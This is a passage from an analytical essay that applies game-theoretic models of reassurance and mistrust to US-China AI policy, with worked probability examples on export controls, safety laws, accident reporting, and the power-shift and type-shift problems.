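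Acemoglu and Wolitzky compare this pattern to the civil wars between Colombia's Liberals and Conservatives, which repeatedly broke out and subsided from 1851. After the worst of them, hard-line leaders agreed in 1957 to share power, so peace did not depend on moderates taking over. The example shows that such cycles are possible, but neither it nor Kydd's model establishes what share of the world's conflicts they make up.

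### Which AI policies would an exploiter avoid?

The United States and China have taken many actions that might reveal something about their payoffs. Most are poor signals, because an exploiter could have its own reasons for taking them. The table lists some of those reasons, along with a version of each action that would appeal less to an exploiter.

| Action | Why an exploiter might do it | What would put an exploiter off |
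|---|---|---|
| **Easing chip export controls** | To earn money or keep the buyer dependent | Selling the equipment to make advanced chips |
| **Passing an AI safety law** | To control its companies or look responsible | Binding its own armed forces and letting outsiders check |
| **Reporting an AI accident** | To win trust cheaply or disguise an attack | Reporting a failure that the rival could not have detected |
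| **Publishing model weights** | To win users from the leading developers | Publishing its best model while it is ahead |

Export controls and model weights are especially hard to interpret because a security seeker might refuse to do what the table describes. A government that feared an AI catastrophe could keep restricting chip sales to limit the world's computing power, and could keep weights secret because nobody can recall them after publication. A promise not to tighten chip controls while China kept an agreement would reveal more than selling chips does, because it would give up a way to exploit China's restraint.

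Companies, not governments, usually decide whether to publish model weights, but a rival may not distinguish a company's decision from its government's. *Demonstrating Restraint*, a February 2026 paper on how America could reassure its adversaries, cites research showing that Chinese military analysts treated Google DeepMind's abilities as an extension of American state power. Beijing could similarly mistake an American company's decision about weights for a signal from Washington.

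Safety laws are more like the domestic reforms that helped Gorbachev. A law that requires developers to test dangerous models protects the country's own citizens even if its rival does nothing, so a security seeker can pass one at little risk. Passing it also suggests that the government takes the danger seriously, which bears on its r and C. A law against large training runs would be a much stronger signal, but most of its value would depend on the rival's restraint, so a security seeker might be too afraid to pass it first.

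The reason for a law matters as well. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, points out that governments often can't tell which issue is driving a rival's behaviour. China's claims in the South China Sea, for instance, might be about natural resources, military power, trade routes or national identity, each with very different implications for the United States. Chinese rules on AI are similarly ambiguous because they may be aimed at political speech. Rules for internal military systems would be harder to explain as censorship because the public never uses those systems.

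Reporting accidents is a small enough step for governments to start with, but a rival learns less from a report if it would have found out about the accident anyway. Suppose Washington puts the chance that Beijing is an exploiter at 35 per cent. If the accident is already obvious, perhaps 95 per cent of security seekers and 90 per cent of exploiters would report it, so a report should lower Washington's estimate only to 34 per cent. If Beijing could easily have hidden the accident, perhaps 80 per cent of security seekers and 40 per cent of exploiters would report it, and a report should lower the estimate to about 21 per cent.

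### When a lead would change everything

An exploiter may behave well for years if the eventual reward for cheating is large enough. Yoder thinks this makes reassurance particularly hard for rising powers. A weak state with hostile aims has good reason to cooperate, because stronger states might otherwise hold it back. In the early 2000s, China largely worked within American-led institutions, but American observers knew that a hostile China would have done the same while it grew.

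Kydd's model shows how AI could make this worse. With t at one third, an exploiter will reveal itself in the first round only if that round's importance is at least a third of what the exploiter could gain by cheating in the second. So far that gain has been 2. If a decisive lead in AI raised it to 6, the first round would need an importance of at least 2, which is also the most a security seeker would risk. If the gain were any larger, no first round would distinguish an exploiter from a security seeker.

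*Demonstrating Restraint* calls this the power shift problem. The paper is mainly about a rival that fears what America would do after gaining overwhelming power through AI, and that might attack to prevent it. In payoff terms, its proposals aim to reduce the rival's exposure, l. If confidence that a victorious America would respect its sovereignty lowered Beijing's l from 2 to 0.5, Beijing's mistrust threshold would rise from 20 to 50 per cent.

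A public promise that would be embarrassing to break might not give that confidence, because American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to China if the United States gained from it. Yoder cites experiments in which the public punished leaders less for broken assurances than for empty threats, or did not punish them at all. Other countries usually punish a state's bad faith in their later dealings with it, but *Demonstrating Restraint* doubts that this would deter a state that no longer needed their cooperation.

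The paper therefore also considers "foreclosure guarantees", which would make it difficult or impossible for America to abuse its power. These include writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that govern AI models, and building hardware that would prevent AI systems from having certain capabilities. According to the paper, credible restraint would be hard to achieve if everyone knew that the United States alone was about to gain overwhelming power. The paper argues that the task is easier in practice, because rivals may doubt that such power is possible, that America will get it, or that America would use it against them.

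The state that receives the signals can also make them easier to trust. Yoder suggests that it could keep some limited protection however well its rival behaves, so that an exploiter gains less by pretending. In the example above, no first step works if cheating on the main issue would be worth 8. If protection cut that to 4, a first step with an importance between 1.33 and 2 would work again, provided the protection did little harm to a security seeker. Alternatively, the receiving state could reduce its pressure on the rival in one region and see what the rival does with its new freedom.

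### When intentions change

Offensive realists argue that a state can almost never be confident about another's intentions, so it should prepare for the worst. Yoder and Haynes reply that a rational state can't ignore a signal that exploiters rarely send. But even a perfect signal shows only what a state wants at the time. *Demonstrating Restraint* calls this the type shift problem. New leaders may want different things, and the same leaders may become more ambitious as domination becomes achievable.

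Suppose Beijing proves beyond doubt that it is a security seeker, but a security seeker has a 6 per cent chance each year of turning into an exploiter. Without new evidence, Washington should put the chance that Beijing has become an exploiter at 17 per cent after three years and 22 per cent after four. If Washington's mistrust threshold is again 20 per cent, the proof would support an agreement for only about three years.

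This is a good argument against relying on a single gesture, but it doesn't justify assuming the worst from the start. The two governments could send new signals regularly, especially after a change of leader. They could also reduce the danger if one of them changed its mind. If inspections raised Washington's threshold to 56 per cent, as in an earlier example, the same proof would last about 13 years.
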